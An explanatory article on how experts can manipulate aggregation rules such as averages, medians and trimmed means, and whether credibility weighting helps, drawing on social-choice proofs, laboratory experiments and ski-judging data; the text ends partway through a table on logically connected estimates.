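# Manipulation of expert aggregation and whether weighting experts by credibility can reduce it

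## What is expert aggregation, and what counts as manipulating it?

Expert aggregation means combining several experts' judgments on a question into one estimate or decision. A central bank does this when its economists disagree about inflation, and so does a conservation agency when its biologists disagree about how many of a rare species are left.

Suppose five engineers must give a town council a single probability that the river will top the levee next spring. Their private estimates are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 40 per cent. An engineer's private estimate is her *belief*, and the estimate she gives the group is her *report*, which can differ from her belief. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, mention the "wet bias" of consumer weather forecasters, who may announce a 25 per cent chance of rain when they believe it is 5 per cent, because people dislike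 being surprised by rain.

An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns the reports into one group judgment. A common one is the *linear pool*, or weighted average, which multiplies each report by that expert's *weight*, the share of influence the rule gives it, and adds up the results. The weights sum to one. With equal weights of one fifth, the linear pool of five honest engineers' reports is 22 per cent. The *median*, the middle report when they are sorted by size, is 20 per cent.

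The engineer who estimated 40 per cent thinks her colleagues are complacent, and she knows that the group will take a plain average. If she reports 100, the average rises from 22 to 34 per cent. If the group used the median instead, the result would stay at 20. If the council has promised to reinforce the levee at anything above 30 per cent, her false report changes the decision. *Manipulation* here means misstating a judgment, or misrepresenting one's credibility, in order to change the group's result or one's own future weight.

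### Galton's ox

In *Vox Populi* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton analysed entries from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors had paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. After discarding 13 defective cards, he found that the median of the other 787 guesses was 1,207 lb, against a true weight of 1,198 lb. He chose the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the entrants would consider any other figure too high or too low.

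Galton was thinking about committ、ees as much as about judging cattle. His examples, according to Karl Pearson's biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* (1924), were a jury assessing damages and a council fixing a sum of money for some purpose. Galton complained that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a line Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*.

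The ox-weighing contest is poor evidence for Galton's complaint about the average. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found copying errors. The corrected median was 1,208 lb, and the mean of the 787 guesses was 1,197 lb, exactly the weight of the ox. But nobody in Plymouth had a reason to shift the crowd's figure. The entry fee discouraged jokers, the prizes went to the best individual guesses, and no decision depended on the crowd's figure. Galton's complaint does apply to juries and spending committees, whose members care what the group's figure turns out to be.

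### Why groups weight experts

Galton gave every card one vote and had little basis for doing otherwise. In a follow-up letter to *Nature*, Galton (1907) doubted that most of the competitors were experts, but he had no facts to test this and suggested that future cards ask for an occupation. A group that knows more about its members can use that information to weight their votes.

Weighting experts by skill can make a group's estimate more accurate. Klein and Sprenger (2013), in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, treat each expert's estimate as the truth plus a random error that is unbiased and independent of the other experts' errors. An expert's variance (the average squared size of her errors) then measures her skill. The expected squared error of a weighted average is the sum of each expert's variance times the square of her weight. This sum is smallest when each weight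 is proportional to one divided by the expert's variance.

If two experts have variances of 1 and 4, weighting them equally gives an expected squared error of 1.25, which is worse than listening to the better expert alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce it to 0.80, which is better than either expert. Klein and Sprenger prove that imperfect weights still beat the plain average if every expert's weight lies between the equal share and the ideal one. But if the group gives the 0.8 to the wrong expert, the expected squared error rises to 2.60.

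Real groups have to estimate the weights, and much of the gain from weighting tends to disappear when they do. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes the "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averaging often does better in practice than weighting schemes that should be superior given enough data. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) still starts from the observation that estimated optimal weights are often worse than equal ones.

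*Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) helps explain why weighting forecasters can fail to beat a plain average. The study uses a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters and covers every trio whose members had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters, 6,648 trios in all. On data not used to set the weights, the plain average beat the estimated optimal weights in about half of the trios. The forecasters were about equally accurate and tended to err in the same direction, so even ideal weights could have improved little on the plain average. With *m* forecasters and *T* past periods, estimating the weights also raises the expected squared error by at least a fraction of about (*m* − 1)/*T*, or 5 per cent for three forecasters and 40 periods. Weighting beats the plain average only if the ideal weights would reduce the error by more than that.

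The case for unequal weights is strong only where abilities differ a lot and the group has good evidence of who the better experts are. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, cite studies that found a substantial gap between people's actual expertise and how expert their colleagues think they are.

### Two motives

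An *outcome-motivated expert* wants the group's judgment or decision to come out a certain way. For example, a councillor who wants a new library might propose an inflated sum because she knows the committee will average its members' proposals.

An *influence-motivated expert* wants as much weight or reputation as possible, whatever the group decides. Election pollsters are the usual example. The website FiveThirtyEight combined their polls into its own forecast, weighted them partly by past performance, and published a rating for each pollster. Roughgarden and Schrijvers point out that a low rating could cost a pollster future business. Such a pollster may not care which candidate wins. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) give another example in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*. The Good Judgment Project, an entrant in a US government forecasting contest, named its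 top 2 per cent of forecasters "Superforecasters" and rewarded them with perks such as paid conference travel.

Most real experts probably have some of each motive, but it matters which one dominates. When organisers weight experts by how well their forecasts score, experts who want influence can gain it by being accurate. But the engineer who wants a stronger levee may be willing to damage their reputation to get it.

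### The forms manipulation takes

*Exaggeration* means reporting a more extreme figure than one believes, as the engineer does to move the average toward her own view. It requires some knowledge of the aggregation rule and a guess about the others' views. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models an online platform that merges several networks of opinion into one consensus. The users know how the merging works and choose what to report on each network.

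*Shading* is subtler, and can move a report towards the other experts' reports or away from them. Martini and Sprenger note that groups may give low weight to opinions far from the average because those opinions seem inaccurate. An expert with an unusual belief can then protect her weight by moving her report towards the others. Freeman and colleagues give an example, using a standard weighting algorithm, in which an expert gains by moving away. She believes an event has a 50 per cent chance, and all her rivals (at least two of them) report zero. She does best by reporting more than 50 per cent, because if the event happens, her rivals all lose weight together and a good score gives her a larger share of the remaining weight.

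Some experts *misreport their opinion on one issue to change the panel's result on another*. A panel might estimate a country's GDP by multiplying its agreed figure for output per worker by its agreed number of workers. A member who thinks the resulting GDP is too low can overstate output per worker, even if she thinks the panel's figure for output per worker is already too high.

Other forms of manipulation target the weights. If the group weights people by their confidence, the obvious way to gain influence is to *overstate confidence*. Klein and Sprenger study experts who rate their own skill against a common benchmark and are weighted accordingly. They find that overconfidence relative to the group typically makes the group's estimate worse, even though everyone in their model is honest. An expert could exploit the same weakness by inflating her rating on purpose. Where weights depend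 on credentials, Martini and Sprenger warn that an interest group can choose the standard of expertise that favours the result it wants, and they point to climate sceptics who had earned their standing as experts in other fields.

An expert can also *earn trust in order to use it later*. She answers accurately for years, gains weight, and then uses it to sway the one decision she cares about. Suppose the engineer at 40 per cent has a weight of 0.4, leaving 0.15 for each of her colleagues. Honest reports now give 26.5 per cent. If she reports 100, the group's estimate rises to 50.5, compared with 34 for the same lie under equal weights. Each point of exaggeration moves the linear pool by her weight, so credibility-based weighting (any rule that sets weights by a measure of how trustworthy or accurate each expert is) makes a trusted liar more dangerous than an equal vote would.

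*Collusion* is coordinated misreporting by several participants. If the engineers at 25 and 40 per cent both agree to say 100, the plain average rises to 49. With *false identities*, one participant runs several accounts to gain undue weight, which can shift even the median. Four extra accounts, all repeating the fifth engineer's honest 40 per cent, would make 40 the middle report of nine. Each of those reports would match the engineer's real belief, but they would mislead others about how many people hold it. A rule that gives newcomers little weight until they have a record makes this attack slower and harder, which is one point in favour of weighting.

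### Three tests of a rule

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no one can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) say a member can manipulate a rule when honest reporting leaves the group's figure away from her own belief and some false report would move it towards that belief. By this standard, the plain average is not strategy-proof, but the median is for a single question. Dietrich and List say that whether people act on an opportunity to manipulate depends on what they know of the others' judgments and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome.

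Their definition assumes that a member wants the group to adopt her belief, but a member who wants a particular decision may prefer a different figure. Suppose the engineer whose belief is 20 per cent would like the group to say 35, so that the council reinforces the levee. Under the median, reporting 35 instead of 20 raises the group's figure from 20 to 25, which is closer to what she wants. A strategy-proof rule gives each member a reason to report the figure she wants the group to adopt, which is her belief only if she wants the group to share it.

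A *proper scoring rule* works on the expert's score and leaves the group's result aside. It is a way of scoring probability forecasts under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The standard example is the quadratic score, a penalty of (*p* − *r*)², where *p* is the reported probability and *r* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert with belief *b* who reports *p* expects a penalty of

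*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*²

= (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* = *b*, so she minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting her true belief. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) calls a rule with this property *strictly proper*. If the engineer who believes 40 per cent reports 100, her expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.60. If she values a stronger levee more than avoiding that increase, she will still report 100.

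A scoring rule can look reasonable and still reward experts for misreporting their beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that if the penalty is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), an expert who believes the event has a 49 per cent chance does best by reporting zero.

A weighting rule is *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting maximises an expert's expected weight. Freeman and colleagues require this to hold whatever the other experts report, and they define weight as the expert's share in the next round. Using a proper score does not guarantee incentive compatibility, because an expert's share also depends on the other experts' scores. The quadratic score is proper, but in their example it still gives an expert a reason to shift her report away from her rivals' reports. The definition does not cover an expert who plans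 several rounds ahead, or one who wants weight only for what she can later do with it.

### Honest error and bias

Experts can also be wrong without trying to mislead anyone. Klein and Sprenger imagine an environmentalist and a company employee who estimate how industrial development will affect a natural habitat. Both are intellectually honest and have the same information, but their training and attitudes push their estimates in different directions. Each reports what they believe, so neither is manipulating the group.

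Weighting may still help. The weighted estimate is more accurate than the equally weighted one if the weights improve on equal ones in the sense described earlier and the weighted sum of the biases is smaller in magnitude than their plain average. It can be less accurate if the most biased experts get the most weight. No set of weights changes a bias that all the experts share, because the weights sum to one.

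The group often cannot tell from a single report whether an expert is biased or manipulating the result. An engineer who says 100 per cent may be lying, or she may be sincerely alarmed. A rule that weights experts by past accuracy can reduce the influence of both kinds of expert without distinguishing them. But a biased expert is likely to show the same bias on every similar question, including those the organisers use to score her, whereas a manipulator can answer those questions honestly and report falsely only on the decision she wants to change.

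## Do averages, trimmed averages and medians invite exaggeration?

In the simplest case, experts answer one numerical question, and the group fixes their weights before anyone reports. Each expert is outcome-motivated and wants the group's figure to be as close as possible to her own belief. Nobody will score her report afterwards, so its only use to her is to move the result.

### Exaggeration under a weighted average

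Call her belief *b* and her weight *w*. Multiply each of the other experts' reports by its weight, add up the products, and call the total *S*. If she reports *r*, the linear pool comes to

*wr* + *S*.

Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *r* gives the report that brings the group to her own belief:

*r* = (*b* − *S*)/*w*.

If the answer lies off the scale, she reports the nearest end. The pool still falls short of her belief, but no permitted report would bring it closer.

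Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, the other four experts report 40, 40, 50 and 50, and she believes 60. With equal weights of 0.2, the others contribute 36 to the pool, and an honest report brings it to 48. The formula gives 120, which is above the maximum, so she reports 100 and the pool rises to 56. If her weight is instead 0.4 and the others have 0.15 each, the others contribute 27, and an honest report brings the pool to 51. A report of 82.5 would bring it to exactly 60, while a report of 100 would bring it to 67, higher than she wants.

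The size of her exaggeration, *r* − *b*, equals the gap between her belief and the honest result, divided by her weight. That is 12/0.2 = 60 points in the first case and 9/0.4 = 22.5 in the second. A small weight limits how far she can move the group, but it also makes her best report more extreme. With a weight of 0.05 and the rest shared equally among the others, an honest report gives a result of 45.75 and a report of 100 gives 47.75. Reporting 100 is still her best choice, though it moves the result by only two points. Every expert has a reason to lie unless the honest result already matches her belief.

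Organisers can also limit the effect of exaggeration by narrowing the scale. If they accept only figures between 30 and 70, the expert with a weight of 0.2 can raise the pool from 48 to at most 50. However, an expert whose honest estimate is 85 cannot report it.

To do this, she needs only a rough idea of what her colleagues will report on average. If her weight is 0.2 and her belief is 60, her best choice is to report 100 whenever the others average 50 or less.

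The other experts can also work out how to exaggerate. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, report that Renault and Trannoy proved in 2005 that the plain average has exactly one equilibrium when no two people want the same figure. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only her own report. Here, everyone who wants a higher figure than the result reports the top of the scale, and everyone who wants a lower one reports the bottom. At most one person reports anything in between, and if someone does, the result is the figure she wants.

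The five levee engineers' beliefs of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 40 per cent average 22. If all five report strategically, the lowest three report 0, the highest reports 100, the engineer at 25 reports 25, and the average is 25. The exaggerations largely cancel out, but four of the five reports are false, and nobody reading them could tell what the engineers think.

Unequal weights change this contest a good deal. An expert with weight *w* can always raise the pool to 100*w*, or to her own belief if that is lower, even if everyone else reports 0. Suppose the engineer at 40 has a weight of 0.4 and her colleagues have 0.15 each. If they all report 0 and she reports 100, the pool is 40, which is the figure she believes, although her colleagues, who hold 60 per cent of the weight, all believe 25 or less. Honest reports would have given 26.5.

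### Why exaggeration does not pay under a median

Suppose an expert's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that she has one favorite figure and likes the group's figure less the further it is from her favorite in either direction. Suppose also that an odd number of experts report and the median of their reports is *m*.

If her belief is below *m*, she would like a lower result. But her report is already below the median, so lowering it further doesn't change the median, and raising it either leaves the median unchanged or raises it. The same argument applies in reverse if her belief is above *m*, and if it equals *m*, she already has the result she wants. No false report helps her, whatever the others report, so the median is strategy-proof.

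In the running example the median is 50. The expert who believes 60 can report 100, and the median remains 50.

The argument also covers collusion. If several experts all want a figure lower than the median, their reports are already below it, and lowering them together changes nothing. If one member wants a higher figure and another wants a lower one, no change suits both. The argument does not cover false identities, which add reports to one side.

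Dietrich and List explain the difference between the average and the median by what happens when a member adopts the group's result. Suppose half the members report 10 and half report 20, so the average is 15. If a member who reported 10 is persuaded to report 15 instead, the average rises above 15. Dietrich and List prove that any rule whose result can move in this way gives someone, in some situation, an opportunity to manipulate. The median does not move when a member adopts it, because it depends on which side of the middle each report lies, not on how far away the report is.

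Because the median doesn't depend on how far each estimate lies from it, it can be less accurate than the average when everyone is honest. If the experts' errors follow a normal distribution, the median of a large group has an expected squared error about 57 per cent higher than the average's. A group that trusts its members completely should usually prefer the average.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out that the proof for the median also works for the lowest report, the second lowest, or any other fixed place in the ranking. If a safety board adopted the second-highest estimate of a risk, for example, no member could gain by exaggerating.

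Under a strategy-proof rule, an expert can't gain by lying, but she may not lose by it either. An expert who is sure her belief is below the median can report 0 instead without changing the median. Similarly, if five experts all believe 50 but report 70, none of them can shift the median by changing only her own report.

### Weighted medians, and where they fail

The weighted median, *m*, is the report at which the total weight, added up from the lowest report to the highest, reaches one half.

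With fixed weights, this rule is also strategy-proof. If an expert's belief is below *m*, the reports below *m*, including hers, carry less than half the weight. She can't lower the result, because that would take more weight below *m* and hers is already counted there. If her belief is above *m*, the reports at or below *m* carry at least half the weight without hers. She can't raise the result, because the running total reaches one half by *m* whatever she reports.

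In the running example, an expert with a weight of 0.4 and a belief of 60 cannot raise the weighted median above 50, although the same weight in a linear pool let her move the result to 60. The contrast is larger in the levee example, where the engineer with a weight of 0.4 could nearly double the linear pool by reporting 100 instead of 40, but the weighted median is 25 either way. A group can therefore weight its members by credibility without rewarding exaggeration. It still has to choose the weights well, because an expert with more than half the weight decides the result alone, and her honest report can still be wrong if her judgment is poor.

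The proof no longer holds if the weights depend on the reports. Suppose a panel gives no weight to any report more than 10 points from the plain average, then takes the median of the rest. In the running example, the honest reports average 48, so the panel ignores the expert at 60. The remaining reports are 40, 40, 50 and 50, and their median is 40 or 45, depending on how the panel settles ties.

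She can do better in two ways. If she reports 55, the average is 47, all five reports including hers count, and the median is 50. If she reports 100, the average is 56, and neither her report nor the two reports of 40 count, so the median is again 50. In both cases her report changes whose reports count, and this cannot happen under the fixed weights that the proof assumes.

The same problem arises if the group weights experts by their stated confidence. If a claim of certainty gave the expert at 60 more than half the weight, the result would be 60.

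In *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, Laraki and Varloot (2021) take the experts' weights as given and call a rule strategy-proof if no expert can gain by misreporting, whatever the weights. Weights based on past accuracy can be taken as given in any one round, because they are set before the experts report. But an expert's report can affect the weights in later rounds, and an expert who looks ahead may take that into account.

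### The whole family of strategy-proof rules

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin identified which rules are strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) explains that the organisers add *n* − 1 fixed reports, known as phantom votes, to those of the *n* experts and take the median of them all. Every strategy-proof rule that treats experts alike and accepts any figure they all agree on has this form.

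With five experts there are four phantoms. If two are at 0 and two are at 100, the result is the ordinary median. If all four are at 0, the result is the lowest report. If all four are at 20, the result is 20 unless every expert is on the same side of 20. This last rule might suit a group that wants to change an existing figure only when its members agree on the direction.

Phantoms spread evenly at 20, 40, 60 and 80 produce a rule that matches the plain average whenever every expert reports either 0 or 100. Jennings and colleagues prove that no other strategy-proof rule has this property. The rule also gives the figure that the plain average reaches once everyone exaggerates. For the five engineers, the median of their honest beliefs and the four phantoms is 25, the same figure their contest of false reports ended on. A group willing to accept that result could use the phantoms and collect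 honest reports as well.

In Laraki and Varloot's version for unequal weights, the result is the highest figure *y* such that the experts reporting *y* or more hold at least *y* per cent of the weight. When the engineer at 40 has a weight of 0.4, this gives 40, again the same as the linear pool in equilibrium. So strategy-proofness alone doesn't stop a heavily weighted expert from getting the result she wants. The ordinary weighted median gives 25 for the same beliefs and weights.

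All of these results depend on single-peaked preferences. Imagine an engineer who most wants a figure of 35, which would get the levee rebuilt. Her second choice is 10, which would close the matter, and she would hate 25, which would bring years of inspections. If her colleagues report 10, 10, 25 and 40, a report of 35 makes the median 25, but a report of 0 makes it 10, so she has a reason to lie even under the median. Jennings and colleagues recall the general result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If people can have any preferences and every option can win, the only strategy-proof rules are those in which one person always decides.

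### Forecasts that are whole distributions

Experts often give more than a single number. An engineer might give a probability for every possible flood height. Laraki and Varloot extend the median to this case by taking it separately at each threshold. Suppose three engineers put the chance that the river stays below three metres at 90, 70 and 40 per cent. The group takes the median, 70, and does the same at every other height. Together, these medians make up the group's forecast. No engineer can move the group's probability at any threshold towards her own by misreporting. This helps when a decision will depend on a threshold that nobody has chosen yet.

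Laraki and Varloot had in mind questions such as volcanic eruptions and irreversible warming, where the outcome may be too distant or too catastrophic for organisers to pay experts for accurate forecasts. They also mention the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency follows the committees' advice about 70 per cent of the time, and members' conflicts of interest have caused several controversies.

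The threshold method can lose minority views. If two engineers are certain of a three-metre flood and the third is certain of four metres, the group's forecast is certain of three metres. Using evenly spread phantoms instead gives a probability of two-thirds to three metres and one-third to four. But that version can assign zero probability to a range of heights that every engineer considers possible.

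The guarantee also depends on how experts judge closeness. Some might compare the group's forecast for each outcome with their own, without caring that three metres is nearer to four than to ten. Laraki and Varloot prove that with four or more possible outcomes, no rule protects against both kinds of expert unless one person dictates the forecast. The proof assumes the rule must preserve any certainty the experts share.

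### Trimmed averages

A trimmed average discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. It has been used to score figure skating and to calculate the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR. It seems like a sensible compromise because it uses more of the reports than the median does but ignores the most extreme ones.

With a trimmed average, an extreme report can change which other reports the rule keeps, even if the rule discards the extreme report itself. In the running example, dropping the highest and lowest reports leaves 40, 50 and 50, which average 46.7. The expert at 60 cannot raise this average by reporting 100, because the rule already discards her report. But if one of the experts at 50 reports 100, the rule discards her report and keeps the 60. The average of 40, 50 and 60 is 50, which is what she wanted.

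Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, worked out what happens when everyone reasons this way. The ordinary idea of equilibrium is little help. With any trimming at all, everyone reporting the same arbitrary figure is an equilibrium, because the rule would discard a lone dissenter's report. Louis and colleagues therefore look for a *strong equilibrium*, in which no group of experts can all benefit by changing their reports together.

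They prove that a strong equilibrium always exists and that its result is unique. Unless the rule discards everything except the median, every expert who wants a lower figure than the result reports the bottom of the scale, and every expert who wants a higher one reports the top. Experts on the same side share an interest, so they gain by moving further out together as long as at least one of their reports remains after trimming.

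The result follows from counting. Suppose *j* of the *n* experts want a higher figure and report 100, and the rest report 0. After the rule discards *t* reports at each end, the average of the remainder is

100(*j* − *t*)/(*n* − 2*t*).

If this figure lies between the beliefs of the two camps, it is the equilibrium result. Otherwise, some expert in the middle adjusts her report until the average matches her own belief, which becomes the result. In Moulin's terms, trimming moves the phantoms outward. With five experts, the plain average puts them at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Dropping the highest and lowest reports moves them to 0, 33, 67 and 100, and the median puts two at 0 and two at 100.

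Louis and colleagues illustrate this with five people whose preferred figures, on a scale of 0 to 100, are 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Equilibrium reports | Equilibrium result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 39 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 40 |
| Average of the middle three | 35 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 33 |
| Median | 25 | 0, 0, 25, 100, 100 | 25 |

The reports are equally extreme with and without trimming. Under the median, the reports in the table are one equilibrium, and honest reporting by everyone is another.

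Trimming can even make a moderate expert less honest. When the five engineers played the game under the plain average, the one who believed 25 reported 25. If the group drops the highest and lowest reports, she has to report 75 to keep the result at 25, because trimming removes the 100 that offset her colleagues' zeros.

Louis and colleagues also prove that more trimming either leaves the equilibrium result unchanged or moves it towards the median member's preferred figure and away from the middle of the scale. When members report honestly, more trimming can instead move the result away from the median member's figure. In their second example, the preferred figures are 0, 0, 30, 36 and 100. Honest reports give 33.2 under the plain average, 22 with light trimming and 30 under the median, while the equilibrium results are 36, 33 and 30 respectively.

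For a panel trying to estimate something, light trimming is therefore hard to recommend as a way to stop exaggeration, because it discards information and, in theory, leaves the incentive to exaggerate in place. Trimming is better known for a separate advantage, which is that it protects an average against honest outliers.

### What people did in the laboratory

The theory assumes that people calculate and coordinate a lot, so Louis and colleagues tested it on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, groups of five had to agree on a number from 1 to 100. The organisers gave each student an ideal number and paid more the closer the group's number came to it. Each student used only one of the three rules. Nearly every session ran for 80 rounds, with new groups every round. Students could see each other's ideal numbers and current votes, and could change their own vote until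 the round closed after 21 to 25 seconds.

The group's number was on average 16.95 points from the median member's ideal under the plain average, 13.26 when the rule dropped the highest and lowest votes, and 2.30 under the median. The theory predicts this order. Under both kinds of average, most votes were at one end of the scale. Louis and colleagues could describe the group results under these two rules as a mixture of the equilibrium prediction, weighted 77 per cent, and the prediction for honest voting, weighted 23 per cent.

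Light trimming barely improved honesty. Votes were on average 20.28 points from the voter's own ideal under the plain average, 19.53 under the trimmed average and 12.54 under the median. The difference between the plain and trimmed averages was not statistically significant. Trimming made the members with the most extreme ideals somewhat more honest, as one would expect, since the rule discards their votes anyway. But the group's number was slightly further from the result honest votes would have produced with trimming (9.41 points) than without it (8.45).

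Under the median, members voted more honestly when their votes could affect the result. The median member's vote was on average 2.78 points from her ideal. Members at the extremes voted 18.60 points from theirs, about as far as under the plain average, because almost no vote they could cast would have changed the result.

These distances are not typical of committees. Louis and colleagues chose sets of ideal numbers for which the three rules should give different results, and left out the many cases in which they would agree. The live display of votes also made it easier for students to find the equilibrium.

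*Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the later version of the study, finds that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of the worst-off member. In the five-person example, as the equilibrium result falls from 40 to 33 to 25, the average distance from people's preferred figures falls from 29 to about 28 and then to 26, but the person at 85 goes from 45 points away to 52 and then 60. Under the plain average, a minority can partly protect itself by exaggerating, and the median removes that protection.

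Puppe and Rollmann had 120 participants in Karlsruhe divide a budget of 100 units among three projects, again in groups of five with assigned preferences. Half used the average of the proposals. The other half used the median for each project, scaled up or down where necessary so that the shares added up to 100. Because of this scaling, the median rule is not fully strategy-proof.

When proposals were averaged, only about 6 per cent were honest. Even people who knew only their own preferences quickly learned to exaggerate, and their share of honest proposals fell from 21 per cent in the first round to 2 per cent in the fifth. Keeping experts' beliefs secret from one another therefore may not prevent exaggeration if the experts can see the results and try again.

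The scaled median produced more honesty, but still only 19 per cent of proposals were honest. About 60 per cent of proposals were best responses to honest colleagues, so much of the dishonesty did not leave the liars worse off. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had tried to "irritate the others". Participants whose proposals could decide the result were more honest than the rest, at 42 per cent against 19 per cent when everyone knew everyone's preferences.

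Some participants could also have manipulated the scaled median, but none of them used the opportunity. In one set of preferences, a participant wanted a division of 20, 20 and 60, and honest proposals would have given 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By proposing 35, 35 and 30, she could have obtained exactly what she wanted. No one in that position, or in a similar one in another set of preferences, found the right false proposal. People can usually manipulate the average, by contrast, just by asking for as much as possible. A rule that people can manipulate only by solving a hard problem may be safe enough in practice, though professionals with more at stake would have more reason to solve it.

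Participants also had higher payoffs under the scaled median, averaging 39.27 per round compared with 33.33 under the average. In theory the two rules should have led to the same divisions, so Puppe and Rollmann attribute the difference to how people behaved under each rule.

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, ran an experiment in which groups chose the quantity of a public good by averaging their votes. Theoretical models gave different predictions of how much people would distort their votes. Puppe and Rollmann consider the results consistent with their own finding that people vote strategically when the profitable vote is easy to work out. Lior and Hurley (2002), in *Combining expert judgment*, compared trimmed averages in simulations that assume a given probability of strategic voting. Such simulations can show how well a trimmed average withstands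 a certain amount of exaggeration, but not how much exaggeration the rule provokes, which is what Louis and colleagues set out to measure.

### Assigned preferences and beliefs about facts

In the Cyprus and Karlsruhe experiments, the organisers told participants which outcome to want. Nobody was estimating anything, and there was no true answer. The results are good evidence about what people do when they want to move a group's figure, but weaker evidence about expert panels.

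They cannot show which rule is most accurate, because there was no true value to estimate. The students also had no reason to learn from one another. A student whose ideal number was 60 still wanted 60 after seeing that the others wanted 40, whereas an engineer who believes the answer is 60 may decide she was wrong when she finds that four competent colleagues believe it is between 40 and 50. And a student may feel no qualms about voting 100 in a game, whereas an expert who signs a false estimate is lying about her professional opinion.

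These differences mostly suggest that real experts would exaggerate less. But experts who want the right answer won't necessarily report honestly. Louis and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Austen-Smith and Banks that jurors who all want the correct verdict may do better by not voting for the verdict each of them believes. A juror's vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and she should treat that split as evidence. The proof that the median is strategy-proof does not cover experts who want the right answer, because it assumes that each expert's preferred figure stays the same whatever the others know.

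None of these experiments used unequal weights, so the argument that weighted medians resist exaggeration rests on the proof. Louis and colleagues leave unequal weights, incomplete information and shared uncertainty about the facts for later work.

### Ski judges before and after trimming

Some evidence comes from professionals who judge real performances. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks and judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, a run's result was the average of five judges' scores. The ski federation then moved to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. Krumer and colleagues collected 29,383 scores from before and after the change and, for each run, compared the score from a judge of the skier's own nationality with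 the other judges' scores.

Before the change, judges scored their compatriots 0.365 points higher than the other judges did. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In men's events before the change, the compatriot judge gave the highest score on the panel 28.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected of an unbiased judge. Afterwards the figure was 19.4 per cent, compared with an expected 16.7 per cent on the larger panel.

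A judge who cared only about the result would have had little reason to change. A very high score for a compatriot still helps after trimming, because it keeps the second-highest score in the average. Krumer and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation did give judges a reason to change. The official public results show the discarded scores struck out, and a judge who wants to look unbiased would rather not have hers among them. The students in Cyprus did not have this concern, because they did not know who was in their group and met new partners every round.

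The evidence that trimming caused the improvement is only moderate. Bias fell by about two-thirds across all events, but the drop was not statistically significant. It was significant in the men's finals, where bias fell from 0.635 to 0.105 points, but in the women's finals bias hardly changed, from 0.477 to 0.468. The larger panel could have reduced bias by at most 20 per cent. It is harder to separate the effect of trimming from that of an automatic alert, introduced after the 2019/20 season, which warned the head judge when scores were far apart. Krumer and colleagues note that the spread of scores within a run did not shrink once the alert was in use, which is evidence against the alert as the explanation, but they had no comparable competitions that kept the old rule.

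## What changes when the questions are logically connected?

A majority vote on a yes/no question is a median, with "no" counted as 0 and "yes" as 1, so nobody can gain by lying about a single question. This protection can fail when the answers to several questions together determine the answer to another.

Suppose a town will build a bridge only if the site is stable (condition A) and the budget is sufficient (condition B). Three experts judge both conditions, and the town follows the majority on each.

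| | A: site stable | B: budget sufficient | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Expert 2 | yes | no | no |
| Expert 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Majorities accept both conditions, so the town builds the bridge, although two of the three experts would reject it. Expert 2 wants to block the bridge and thinks the site is stable, but if she says it is unstable, condition A fails by two votes to one and the town doesn't build. Expert 3 could do the same by falsely denying that the budget is sufficient.

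Dietrich and List analyse a case of this form in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007). An expert who opposes the bridge and cares only about the decision never does worse by denying both conditions. If every expert votes to get the decision they want, the town reaches the same decision as if it had asked only whether to build, and its findings about the site and the budget are worthless. Asking only that question would remove the incentive to lie but leave the town without agreed reasons for its decision. Experts have no incentive to lie in separate votes on the conditions if they care about getting the findings right and not about the bridge.

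### Estimates that contradict each other

Dietrich and List (2026) give a numerical example in which three economists estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Economist 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
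| Economist 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

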